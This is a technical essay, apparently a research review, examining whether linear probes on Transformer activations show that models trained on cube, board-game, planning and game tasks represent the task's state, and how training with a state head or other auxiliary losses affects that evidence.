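The probes did better on some predicates than on others. In Blocksworld, they predicted perfectly whether the arm was empty but did poorly on which block was on which. In Logistics, they did worst on the locations of packages. Emami and colleagues report these results only for models trained on random walks to predict actions alone, so the results don't show whether writing out the states would have helped.

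Part of this unevenness comes from the scoring, as Emami and colleagues suggest. If a predicate is true in a share $p$ of cases, a probe that always answers "true" has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. This baseline is 0.67 for a predicate that is true half the time, such as whether the arm is empty. With five blocks, there are 20 possible statements of the form "block $x$ is on block $y$", and at most four can be true at once, so the baseline for these predicates is at most 0.33.

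The low scores are also hard to reconcile with the near-perfect ones for valid actions. The arm can lift block 1 off block 2 only if block 1 is on block 2, so a probe that identifies valid actions depends on information about which block is on which. This may be because the model computes a fact only when an action makes it relevant. After the words for lifting block 1 off block 2, the activations need to reflect whether that action is possible, but they don't need to list the positions of all the other blocks. A cube probe has to recover such a complete list at every step, which is a harder test than identifying whether one action is possible.

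#### The model's own choices

Emami and colleagues also counted how often a model gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one.

| Task and training | Random walk | Random walk++ | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, actions only | 80% | 36% | 9% |
| Blocksworld, states written out | 83% | 20% | 19% |
| Logistics, actions only | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Logistics, states written out | 79% | 27% | 4% |

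The models trained on optimal plans did very badly on this test, although probes could read from their activations which actions were valid. This mismatch reflects the training data more than the representation. A model trained on optimal plans should give nearly all its probability to one good action. Its training doesn't teach it to rank a valid but useless action above an impossible one, since neither appears in the data. Random walks do teach this, because every valid action can come next. Random walk++ plans leave out valid actions that lead back to an earlier state, which probably explains why models trained on them score lower.

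The mismatch also appeared on larger problems. The models were trained on three to five blocks, and Emami and colleagues tested the action-only versions on six to ten. Probes for valid actions still worked well on all of these models. But the models trained on random walks, which had ranked actions best on small problems, reached none of the goals. With six blocks, the models trained on random walk++ plans reached 53% of the goals and those trained on optimal plans reached 59%. With ten blocks, the figures were 0% and 6%. So a model can represent which actions are possible without being able to choose a sequence that reaches the goal.

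### Why move legality matters

The explanation below is an inference from these results and the rules of each task, not a finding of any one study. Action-only training teaches a model about the state only if knowing the state helps it predict the next action. How much this knowledge helps depends on the task and on how the researchers chose the training actions.

Suppose an Othello board has 40 empty squares and 10 legal moves, and the next move is a random legal one. A model that tracks only which squares are empty does best by spreading its probability evenly over all 40, for a loss of $\log 40 \approx 3.69$. A model that also computes which moves are legal can reduce its loss to $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. Othello-GPT learns to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, as Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*.

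The same calculation works for the other tasks. Blocksworld with five blocks has 50 possible actions, and when all the blocks are on the table only 5 of them are valid. The small cube always has nine legal turns.

| Training actions | Lowest loss without tracking the state | Lowest loss with the state |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, random legal moves | 3.69 | 2.30 |
| Blocksworld, random valid actions | 3.91 | 1.61 |
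| Small cube, random turns | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Small cube, one correct turn | 2.20 | 0 |

A model can't learn about a cube's state by predicting random turns, because tracking the squares doesn't help predict them. It needs to train on good moves. This is the main difference from Othello, where random moves are excellent training data.

Good moves contain the necessary information. A complete solution even identifies the starting state exactly, since running it backwards from a solved cube recovers that state. But learning from good moves is difficult for two reasons.

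In Othello, a model can predict moves better as soon as it knows a little about the board. If it learns only that a new disc must touch an existing one, it can already rule out many squares, and each further detail rules out more. When a cube is far from solved, the colours of a few squares probably help very little in predicting the best turn, so the model may have to represent most of the state, and learn how to use it, before its loss falls much. Allchin's parity task is an extreme case, because knowing all but one of the symbols gives no information about whether the number of 1s is even.

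The cube model may also have less need to update the state as it goes. It receives the whole scramble at the start, so in principle it could work out a solution before producing any moves. Othello-GPT can't work out random moves in advance, so it has to account for each one as it arrives.

#### How much of the state legality teaches

If Othello-GPT learns about the board from which moves are legal, it should best represent the squares that affect legality. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They divided the squares at each step by whether they affect the next legal moves, and found that probes read the squares that do better than the squares that don't.

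They also estimated how much different parts of the training signal contributed to each representation. For relevant squares, the 95% confidence interval for the total contribution was 12.1 to 19.1 on their scale. For the other squares, the interval was 4.4 to 10.1, and the part of the contribution that came directly from predicting the next move was indistinguishable from zero.

Rofin and colleagues identify two reasons why the model still learned about the other squares. First, a square that is irrelevant now may matter several moves later, when the model can attend to the earlier activation. Second, a Transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it tends to repeat at other positions a computation it learned for one.

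*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) offers further support from models that were trained on Othello moves and then fine-tuned to output the board. The boards they produced were often wrong but still gave the correct set of legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, when a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Their probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game.

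The evidence on good moves is less clear. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello model on championship games, in which experts chose moves to win. Even nonlinear probes got at least 9.4% of squares wrong on this model, compared with 1.7% on the model trained on random legal moves. This fits the idea that a model learns more about the board from random legal moves than from good ones. However, the championship model trained on only about 112,000 games, while the other trained on 20 million, which could also explain the gap.

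The planning study is evidence against a strong version of the idea. Its models represented valid actions almost perfectly even after training on optimal plans, which never show most of the valid alternatives. The models' earlier training on text and code, or the tasks' simpler rules, may explain this result, but training on optimal actions evidently didn't prevent it.

Gluing some neighbouring pieces of the cube together would test this explanation directly, because it blocks certain turns in certain positions and so makes legality depend on the state. If the explanation is right, a Transformer trained only to predict random legal turns of the glued cube should learn where the glued pieces are, while the same training on an ordinary cube should teach it nothing about the state. The glued-cube model might learn little about the other pieces, since legality would depend on them much less.

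## The case that the probe gain reflects the training target

Gupta and colleagues trained their state-predicting models with a linear layer that outputs the colour of every square, and tested all their models with nearly the same kind of layer. A sceptic can object that the higher probe accuracy of the state-trained models shows little more than that the training worked. The sceptic can accept that these models have the colours in their activations and solve more cubes, but still argue that the probe score isn't independent evidence of a better representation, because only the state-trained models were trained for something very close to the test.

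### The state head is already a linear probe

Take one square and the last layer's activation $h$. For any matrix $M$ with six rows, let $\mathcal{L}(M)$ be the average over a fixed set of examples of

$$-\log\left[\mathrm{softmax}(Mh)\right]_{c},$$

where $c$ is the true colour. If $W$ is the state head's matrix for this square, the head's loss is $\mathcal{L}(W)$. Fitting a probe means searching for the matrix $V$ with the lowest loss. Since $W$ is one of the candidates,

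$$\min_V \mathcal{L}(V) \leq \mathcal{L}(W).$$

The best linear probe at the layer the head reads has a loss no higher than the head's on the same examples.

A low loss also limits the error rate. If the probe gets a square wrong, some other colour has at least as high a probability as the true one, so the true colour's probability is at most 1/2 and the loss on that example is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The error rate is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. If the head's average loss is 0.07, the best probe gets at least about 90% of the examples right, whether or not the model uses the colours afterwards.

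The probes in the cube study had somewhat more freedom than the head because each timestep had its own probe, while the head used the same matrix for a square at every timestep. This freedom can only lower the best achievable loss. The trained probes may not reach that loss, since each made a single pass through its data with a little weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. The gap is probably small because the training problem is convex.

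The inequality applies to jointly trained models at the end of training, because they keep the state head throughout. It applies to pretrained models only until the researchers remove that head. Action-only models never have a state head, so they have no guaranteed score.

### How the state loss moves the activation

The gradient of the loss shows how training brings this about. Let $w_c$ be the row of $W$ for colour $c$, let $p_c$ be the probability that the head gives that colour, and let $y_c$ be 1 for the true colour and 0 for the others. Then

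$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\, w_c.$$

Gradient descent pushes the activation towards the true colour's row and away from the other colours' rows, in proportion to their probabilities.

Suppose a square is white and the head gives white and yellow a probability of 1/2 each. The gradient is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(w_{\text{white}} - w_{\text{yellow}})$, so a step of size $\eta$ adds $\tfrac{\eta}{2}(w_{\text{white}} - w_{\text{yellow}})$ to the activation. The gap between the white and yellow logits grows by

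$$\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert w_{\text{white}} - w_{\text{yellow}} \rVert^2,$$

which is positive unless the two rows are identical. Each such step makes white and yellow easier for a weighted sum to tell apart.

The coefficients $p_c - y_c$ sum to zero, so each square contributes at most five independent directions. The state loss can therefore push the small cube's activation along at most 24 × 5 = 120 of its 512 dimensions, and the large cube's along at most 270 of 1,024. But training changes the weights, which all examples share, so each activation follows its own gradient only roughly.

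Results from other networks suggest how far this process can go. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, trained networks with a linear output layer to predict robot movements, driving controls and people's ages. By the end of training, the last layer's activations lay almost entirely in the space spanned by the output layer's weight vectors. This collapse didn't happen without weight decay, but a small amount was enough to produce it.

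The effect also appears below the last layer. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found it in several upper layers of eight-layer networks and of convolutional networks for images. In those layers, a linear fit from the activations to the target had about the same error as the whole network.

These networks weren't Transformers, and most of them had only one to three numbers to predict. Weight decay was also probably too weak to cause much collapse in the cube models. On the small cube, the learning rate was 0.00001 and the weight decay 0.01, so weight decay shrank the weights by one part in ten million at each training step. But the gradient argument doesn't depend on weight decay, because the state loss pushes activations along the head's directions either way.

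### What the argument leaves open

The inequality holds for one layer, one set of examples and the features that the head predicts. A probe's success under other conditions would be more informative, and the cube study covers some of those conditions.

| Not guaranteed by the argument | Tested on the cube? |
|---|---|
| Earlier layers | Yes |
| Held-out states | Yes |
| Other kinds of move sequence | Partly |
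| Features that the head doesn't predict | No |
| Persistence after removing the head and fine-tuning | Yes, for state pretraining |

The state head reads only the last layer, but the average probe score of the three layers before it must also have improved. The pretrained small-cube model's 0.75 is a mean over the last four layers, so even if the last layer were perfect, the other three would have to average at least $(4 \times 0.75 - 1)/3 \approx 0.67$. In the model without pretraining, which had a mean of 0.39, the same three layers averaged at most about 0.42, assuming that probes on its last layer did at least as well as a constant guess (0.29).

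The gain at layers without their own head is real but unsurprising. Each layer of a Transformer adds its result to the activation it receives, so the gradient from the head also passes directly to the activations of all earlier layers. The model also has to do some of the work in earlier layers to have the colours computed by the last one.

**Held-out states.** If a model had only memorised its training examples, neither its head nor a probe would do well on new cubes. The test solutions share only nearly solved states with the training solutions, so high accuracy on them means that the model has learned what the turns do. But state prediction trains a model to learn exactly that, so the accuracy doesn't show that the training had any further effect.

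Pretraining used random moves. If the researchers fitted their probes on solutions, as the task suggests, the pretrained models' scores show that the colours remain linearly decodable on a different kind of sequence. Jointly trained models cannot show this because their state loss already applies to solutions. New probes also cannot show whether the colours still lie along the same directions. Running the state head from pretraining, unchanged, on solutions would test this.

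The head is trained to predict every square, so no square can serve as an untrained test. But the head never has to output other properties of the state, such as how many moves the cube is from solved. The colours determine this distance, but it is not a weighted sum of them. If linear probes could decode it better from state-trained models than from action-only models, the inequality could not explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues probed only for colours.

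**Persistence.** This is the best reply the cube study has. The pretrained model still scored 0.75 after fine-tuning, when the inequality no longer applied.

The training settings make it plausible that fine-tuning was too brief to erase the colours. Only weight decay, or gradients from the action loss that happen to overwrite them, could remove colours that the model doesn't use. Weight decay shrinks a weight by about 0.4% over the roughly 42,000 steps of fine-tuning on the small cube, and by about 2% on the large cube, where the learning rate is higher. Unless the action loss interfered with them, directions that the state head had created would have survived fine-tuning almost intact, whether or not the model used them to choose moves.

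### Training with a probe on Flappy Bird

An experiment on a simple video game tests features outside the head's targets, which the cube study did not. In Flappy Bird, a bird flies through gaps between pipes, and the only choice at each moment is whether to flap. In *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, Zahorodnii (2025) trained networks to predict what the bird would sense next and added a linear probe's error to the training loss.

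The bird senses only its distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 180 directions. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, reduced these readings to eight numbers. At each step, a recurrent network received the eight numbers and the current action, and predicted a probability distribution for the next eight numbers and whether the game would end. The training data came from 10,000 games played by an expert program that occasionally acted at random.

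The added term required a linear readout of the network's hidden activation $r_t$ to match true features $f_{k,t}$ of the game:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{k,t} (W_k r_t - f_{k,t})^2.$$

The supervised features were the bird's vertical position, vertical velocity and rotation. The weight $\lambda$ on the probe term ranged from 0 to 64, with 20 networks for each value. The readout has the same function as a state head, except that it predicts continuous values and covers only part of the state.

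The supervised features became easier to decode, as expected from the inequality, and so did the unsupervised ones. After ordinary prediction training ($\lambda = 0$), probes decoded the unsupervised features no better, within measurement error, than they did from an untrained network. They did decode them better when training also supervised three other features at $\lambda = 64$.

Some of the gain on the game's other features, which include information about the pipes, might arise without the network learning anything new about pipes. Suppose these features are heights above the ground, and the network already stores how far a gap is above or below the bird. The gap's height is the bird's height plus that difference, so once training has made the bird's height linearly decodable, a weighted sum also gives the gap's height. The comparison also used only four networks per setting.

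The effect on prediction is harder to dismiss. Adding the probe term lowered the prediction loss on both training and test games, and the loss kept falling as the term's weight increased up to $\lambda = 64$, although such a heavily weighted extra loss might be expected to make the original task harder. A network with the probe term predicted about as well as one twice its size without it. Merely rearranging the activations to suit a probe would not explain this improvement.

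Zahorodnii also tested how predictions drift when a network stops receiving observations and has to continue from its own predictions. Predictions from networks with the probe term drifted less if observations stopped while the bird was between pairs of pipes, but not if they stopped while it was passing through a pair. The pattern was the same in games played by the expert and games with random actions.

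The probe term also made training much more stable. Among networks with 128 hidden units, 30% of those trained with the term reached epoch 500 without diverging, compared with 7.5% of those trained without it. With 256 units, the figures were 62.5% and 10%. The better predictions may therefore come partly from more stable training rather than from information about the bird's position. Supervising the network with features from the wrong moments of the game would help separate these two explanations, as the mismatched observations did in the ALFWorld experiment.

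The extra loss also gives the network extra information. According to the abstract of *Improving World Models using Supervision with Co-Evolving Linear Probes*, another version of the work, the supervised features include additional raw observations. A network trained without this loss has to infer height and speed from distance readings, without being given the correct values. Action-only cube models also train without the correct states, so both comparisons are between models trained with different amounts of information.

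The study does not show whether the benefits persist. Zahorodnii suggests using the probe term early in training and then fading it out, but leaves this for future work. The networks were also recurrent and made predictions without choosing actions. Still, the experiment shows that training through a linear readout can have benefits beyond raising the readout's own score.

### Scores that come from the probe or the input

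There are also two reasons to doubt any high probe score, whether or not the model has a state head. The probe itself may have learned the property, or the property may already have been easy to read from the input.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They tested probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

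| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate, but the nonlinear one could memorise random labels nearly as well as it could learn real ones. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 and 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

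Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probing needs controls but objected to this control task because it always gives a word the same label. In real language, a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. The ideal model for the control task only memorises each word's label, so the task is little like real language.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the question they are studying. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to distinguish hidden states that led to success when patched into a model from those that did not. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than their controls, by an average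 of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The original control task would reveal little about the cube. It depends on the same words appearing in training and testing, but cube states hardly repeat, so a probe could not apply memorised colours to new states. The shuffled version, which shuffles the true colours among states at the same distance from solved, would be more useful because it would show how much of a probe's score comes from information about that distance alone. Neither control addresses the objection about the state head, because both test the probe's ability to learn rather than why the activations suit it.

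#### Untrained networks

An untrained network is a better baseline for checking whether the activations preserve the input in a convenient form. In Othello, training made only a small difference to the error of linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty. In Li and colleagues' untrained network, probe error was lowest after the first layer, at 26.7%, and rose to 28.9% by the eighth, so further random layers made the board slightly harder to read.

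The difference between trained and untrained models is clearer in chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, compared linear probes on both. The F1 score for each type of piece was between about 0.47 and 0.68 on the untrained models and above 0.97 on the trained ones. On untrained models, kings and rooks scored higher than bishops and knights, probably because they tend to stay on their starting squares longer. Regularities of the game can therefore account for half of the apparent success, but training clearly supplied the rest.

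#### Fixed word vectors

An even simpler baseline for language models is a static word embedding, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used such vectors to re-examine a well-known result from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark. They had found that linear probes on the language model Llama-2 could predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died, and they took this as evidence that the model represents the real world.

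Barenholtz ran the same kind of probe on two sorts of fixed vector. One was the average of the word vectors in a name. The other was learned from Wikipedia for the particular place or person. The table gives R-squared on held-out places and people that had a Wikipedia vector.

| Source of the vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
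| Wikipedia vector for the place or person | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The Wikipedia vectors matched the smaller language model on places and Llama-2 on years of death, even though no network processed the names. The vectors had one advantage, because each was already linked to the right place or person, which a language model must work out from the name. On places, Llama-2 had a median error of about 760 km, compared with 2,450 km for the Wikipedia vectors.

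Much of the accuracy came from putting places in the right country. Predicting the average coordinates of a place's true country gives an R-squared of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the models. Within a country, Llama-2's predictions were only weakly correlated with true latitude (0.35) and longitude (0.23). When Barenholtz left a continent out while fitting the probe, the predictions from every representation were worse on average than guessing the mean of that continent's coordinates. A probe can therefore have a high R-squared even if the representation contains nothing like a map.

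#### A cheap baseline for the cube

The nearest equivalent for a cube model is a probe that reads the starting colours and ignores the moves. A turn of the small cube moves 12 of the 24 squares, so after one turn this probe gets a little over half of them right. Two turns of different faces leave six squares untouched, and the probe gets about a third right, including squares that match by luck. After more turns, it does little better than a constant guess.

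For a nine-move solution, this raises the earlier estimate of what a probe can score without tracking the moves from about 0.43 to

$$\frac{0.57 + 0.35 + 4 \times 0.29 + 0.43 + 0.67 + 1}{9} \approx 0.46.$$

The simple baselines make the action-only model's 0.39 look even more like guessing. They can't explain the pretrained model's 0.75, which is far above what the starting colours and nearness to the solved cube provide. The baselines are a reason to distrust middling scores, but a sceptic has to rely on the state head to explain the difference between the two kinds of training.

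### Forward and reverse R-squared

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) used one simulation to examine both problems: random features that are easy to probe, and training through a linear readout. They distinguish two cases in which a probe succeeds. In the first, the property accounts for most of the variation in the activations. In the second, the activations vary in a great many ways, and the property happens to be one that a weighted sum can extract.

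An ordinary probe predicts the property $z$ from the activation $f$, and its R-squared is the forward R-squared. Reverse R-squared measures the prediction in the other direction, as the share of the variance in the activations that a linear function of the property accounts for:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - (Bz + \mu) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \mathbb{E}f \rVert^2},$$

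where the matrix $B$ and the offset $\mu$ are the ones that make the error in the numerator smallest.

Suppose an activation has ten uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance. Two are the horizontal and vertical position of an object, and the other eight are unrelated to its position. A probe can copy the two position coordinates, so the forward R-squared is 1. Position accounts for only two tenths of the activation's total variance, so the reverse R-squared is 0.2. Adding more unrelated coordinates would push the reverse R-squared towards zero and leave the forward R-squared at 1.

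#### The simulation

The property in the simulation was a random point in a square, described by two numbers. A fixed random function turned each point into 256 inputs, and a small nonlinear network turned these into activations. Some networks kept their random initial weights. Others were trained, together with a linear readout, to recover the two numbers, with either strong weight decay or none.

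For random networks, the forward R-squared rose with the number of coordinates in the activation and was close to 1 by about 100 coordinates.

| Network | Forward R-squared | Reverse R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.000 | about 0.2 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 |

An ordinary probe can't distinguish these three networks, although the point's position accounts for a fifth of the variance in one and nearly all of it in another. Weight decay probably matters because reading a number from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights, so penalising large weights favours solutions in which the position accounts for more of the variance.

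The random network's perfect forward score has a mathematical basis. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that, with enough random features, a linear readout can recover any property within a broad class to any desired accuracy. The number of features their bound requires grows with the property's complexity. A point's two coordinates are about as simple as a property can be. The colour of a cube's square after several turns is much more complex, because changing one move can completely change how the colour depends on the scramble and the moves. A random cube model with 512 coordinates would therefore almost certainly fall well short of a perfect score, as the untrained Othello and chess models did.

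#### Trained vision models

The two measures can also give very different results for real models. Kutluozen and colleagues made simple computer-drawn scenes with people and animals in known positions, and probed DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. One version of the model had a forward R-squared of 0.88 for the positions but a reverse R-squared of only 0.18. With random weights, the reverse R-squared was 0.02. Training therefore made the positions explain much more of the variance in the activations, but they still left most of it unexplained. From the smallest to the largest version of DINOv3 tested, the forward R-squared rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the reverse R-squared fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

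A low reverse score isn't necessarily a defect. When a model represents many properties, each can account for only a small share of the variance, but may still matter to the output. Reverse R-squared is also a linear measure, so it is low when a network represents a property faithfully along a curve.

For the cube, reverse R-squared would show how much of the activation the colours account for, which probe accuracy does not measure. A low value in a pretrained model after fine-tuning would suggest that the colours had become a minor part of the activation, even if probes could still read them. A high value would not rule out the sceptic's explanation, because training with a state head could itself produce one. In the simulation, the network with a reverse R-squared of 0.99 was trained only to report two numbers through a linear layer.

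## Which form of state prediction matters

The sceptic's argument depends on the linear state head that the cube models used. Other researchers have had models predict states as text, their own next activation, or the next image of a game. Few of them probed the model for the state. Most measured how well it then did its task, and a better task score doesn't show that the state is easier to read with a linear probe.

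### What a decoder leaves free

Any loss on the state depends on the activations only through a decoder, the part of the network that turns activations into a predicted state. If the activations change in a way that the decoder can undo, the loss stays the same.

Suppose we multiply every activation $h$ by an invertible matrix $A$. If we also replace the state head $W$ with $WA^{-1}$, its predictions don't change, because $WA^{-1}(Ah) = Wh$. The head therefore doesn't determine which direction represents which colour. We can adjust a linear probe in the same way, so its predictions don't have to change either.

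A decoder with nonlinear layers can undo changes that a linear probe can't. In the disc example, such a decoder can compute the current colour from the start state and the turn, so it does equally well whether or not the activation also stores their XOR. Here, a form of state prediction fixes the coordinates if a low loss forces the chosen labels to be linearly decodable, and leaves the coordinates free otherwise.

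### States as text

#### Piece letters in chess games

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained 12-layer Transformers from scratch on chess games. The notation gives each move as two squares, so "f1b5" moves whatever is on f1 to b5. They trained models with and without a change to this notation, which sometimes added the letter of the moving piece, turning "f1b5" into "Bf1b5" for a bishop. The letter reveals one small part of the board state, the type of piece on the starting square.

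One test prompts the model with a game followed by the letter N, for knight, and the model should name a square with a knight that can move. A model trained on 15,000 games was right 91.3% of the time, and one trained on 200,000 games was always right. This test doesn't work for models trained without piece letters, so a second test gives both kinds of model the starting square of a move to complete. The table shows how often the completed move was legal.

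| Training games | Moves only | Moves with some piece letters |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 88.4% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 97.0% |

The letters helped a lot when games were scarce, but they didn't help on this test when games were plentiful. Toshniwal and colleagues trained no probes on activations, so we don't know whether the letters made the board easier to decode linearly. With enough games, the letters may not be able to improve linear decoding much, since Karvonen's linear probes already worked very well on chess models trained on moves alone.

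Text prediction involves a linear readout, because the output layer scores each possible next token with a weighted sum. After the letter N, a low loss requires those scores to separate squares with knights from the rest. But this separation is required only for knights, and only at that token. The model can use the earlier moves when it gets the letter, and it never has to hold the whole board in one activation. Writing full states between actions didn't improve Emami and colleagues' probes, which were already near perfect.

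#### A second decoder

Li, Nye and Andreas (2022), in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, fine-tuned BART, a language model with an encoder that reads the context and a decoder that writes what comes next. They added a second decoder that described the situation from the same encoder activations, in sentences such as "the chest is locked". For a context $T$, continuation $T'$ and situation $S$, training maximizes

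$$\log p(T' \mid T) + \log p(S \mid T).$$

This was tested on a text adventure, with 1,000 training examples. The share of generated actions that were possible in the game rose from 79.4% without descriptions to 81.5% when every example had one. The standard errors were 2.4 and 1.5 points, so the increase could be due to chance. The share reached 83.4% when half the examples had descriptions and the model filled in the rest by sampling several and keeping one that fitted the context and helped to predict the continuation. Adding 9,000 examples without descriptions gave about the same result, 83.6%.

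The choice of facts also mattered. Describing the full state gave 78.0%, no better than describing nothing. The 81.5% came from describing only facts that the player had encountered and that affected the possible next actions. The full state includes objects in rooms the player has never visited, which the model can't predict from the context. A cube has no hidden squares, but the state head must still output colours that don't affect the next move.

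These gains are in task scores, not probe scores. Li, Nye and Andreas reason that the encoder must encode the situation for the second decoder to describe it. By Pimentel and colleagues' argument, though, the information was already there, and training changes only how easily this decoder can extract it. Because the decoder is nonlinear and reads the activations of the whole context, training with it doesn't require the encoder to represent the situation in any particular coordinates.

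#### Two notations for one board

*Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (Kim, Sheng and colleagues, October 2026) fine-tuned language models to choose the best move from a written chess position. Some models also learned to predict the next position and legal moves. The input included the current board, so this extra training taught the effects of moves rather than how to track a hidden state.

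On boards drawn as an 8×8 grid of characters, the extra training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 20.6% to 22.6%. Training on the same number of extra examples of choosing the best move gave 22.2%. Tasks that only involved manipulating the board's text or counting pieces helped less. This comparison, which the cube study lacks, suggests that learning how moves change the board helps more than adding an arbitrary training objective.

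The benefit depended on the notation. FEN, a standard chess notation, writes the board on one line and uses digits for runs of empty squares. For OLMo 3 7B trained in FEN, the extra supervision raised accuracy in FEN from 17.2% to 18.5% but cut accuracy on grids from 15.2% to 7.7%. The two Qwen models improved slightly on grids after the same training, so the drop isn't general. Still, it shows that better state prediction in one format doesn't always produce knowledge that works in another.

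Kim and colleagues scored next-position prediction, which they call a "probe task", from the model's written answers. They did not test whether the board became easier to read from activations.

### Next-Latent Prediction

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that needs no state labels. The Transformer learns to predict the next token as usual and also to produce activations from which a small network can predict its next activation.

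Training works as follows:

1. The Transformer reads a sequence and produces a last-layer activation $h_t$ at each position.
2. A small network $f$ receives $h_t$ and the true next token $x_{t+1}$, and outputs a prediction $\hat h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1})$.
3. The network can continue from its own output, with $\hat h_{t+2} = f(\hat h_{t+1}, x_{t+2})$, for up to $d$ steps.
4. The loss compares these predictions with the activations that the Transformer actually produced:

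$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{SmoothL1}\big(\mathrm{sg}[h_{t+i}],\, \hat h_{t+i}\big).$$

The smooth L1 loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The stop-gradient $\mathrm{sg}$ makes training treat the target as a constant. Without it, the model could lower the loss by making its activations more alike, until in the extreme case they were all identical and so perfectly predictable but useless. The next-token loss already discourages this, but Teoh and colleagues got better results with the stop-gradient. Gradients still reach $h_t$ through the prediction, so training pushes $h_t$ to include whatever the next activation depends on.

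The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}},$$

where the last term penalises differences between the token probabilities computed from the predicted and the actual activations. After training, the Transformer works without the small network.

Suppose a small network has to predict a cube model's activation after the fourth move, given only that move and the activation after the third. The earlier activation would have to contain all the other information needed for the prediction, because the small network can't look back at the scramble at each step, as an ordinary Transformer can.

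#### The belief-state theorem

A belief state is a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. Formally, $h_t$ is a belief state if, for every bounded function $g$ of the future tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}[g(x_{t+1:T}) \mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}[g(x_{t+1:T}) \mid x_{1:t}].$$

Teoh and colleagues prove that $h_t$ is a belief state under two conditions: the output layer gives exactly the true probabilities for the next token, and the small network predicts the next activation exactly. For two future tokens,

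$$P(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2} \mid x_{1:t}) = p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t)\; p\big(x_{t+2} \mid f(h_t, x_{t+1})\big).$$

The right-hand side depends on the past only through $h_t$, and the same step extends this result to any number of tokens. The proof needs only one-step prediction ($d = 1$).

A real model meets neither condition exactly, and the theorem doesn't bound how far a model that nearly meets them may be from a belief state. The theorem's conclusion is also weaker than it may seem, because Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a Transformer's last activation almost always identifies its entire input. The activation therefore already contains the information in a belief state. Next-Latent Prediction adds pressure to arrange that information so that a small network can update it.

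The training sequences determine what a belief state must contain. If a cube model predicts random turns, knowing the cube's state doesn't help, and even a constant activation would satisfy the theorem. Next-Latent Prediction therefore couldn't replace the state head in state pretraining. If the model predicts solutions instead, its belief state must distinguish any two cube states, because each solution identifies the state it starts from. Some function can then recover every colour from the activation, but that function need not be linear.

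#### A sufficient summary that a linear probe can't read

Suppose a player turns the disc over or leaves it alone at random, until someone asks for its colour. A model could store the starting side as $a$ and whether the disc has been turned an odd number of times as $b$. Each turn changes $b$, so its new value is easy to predict. When someone asks for the colour, the small network computes the XOR of $a$ and $b$, and the output layer gives the answer.

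This model can satisfy both conditions of the theorem as closely as one likes. But if the four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common, no linear probe applied before the question can identify the colour more than 75% of the time. The output layer only needs a linear readout of the next token, and the next token doesn't depend on the colour until the question.

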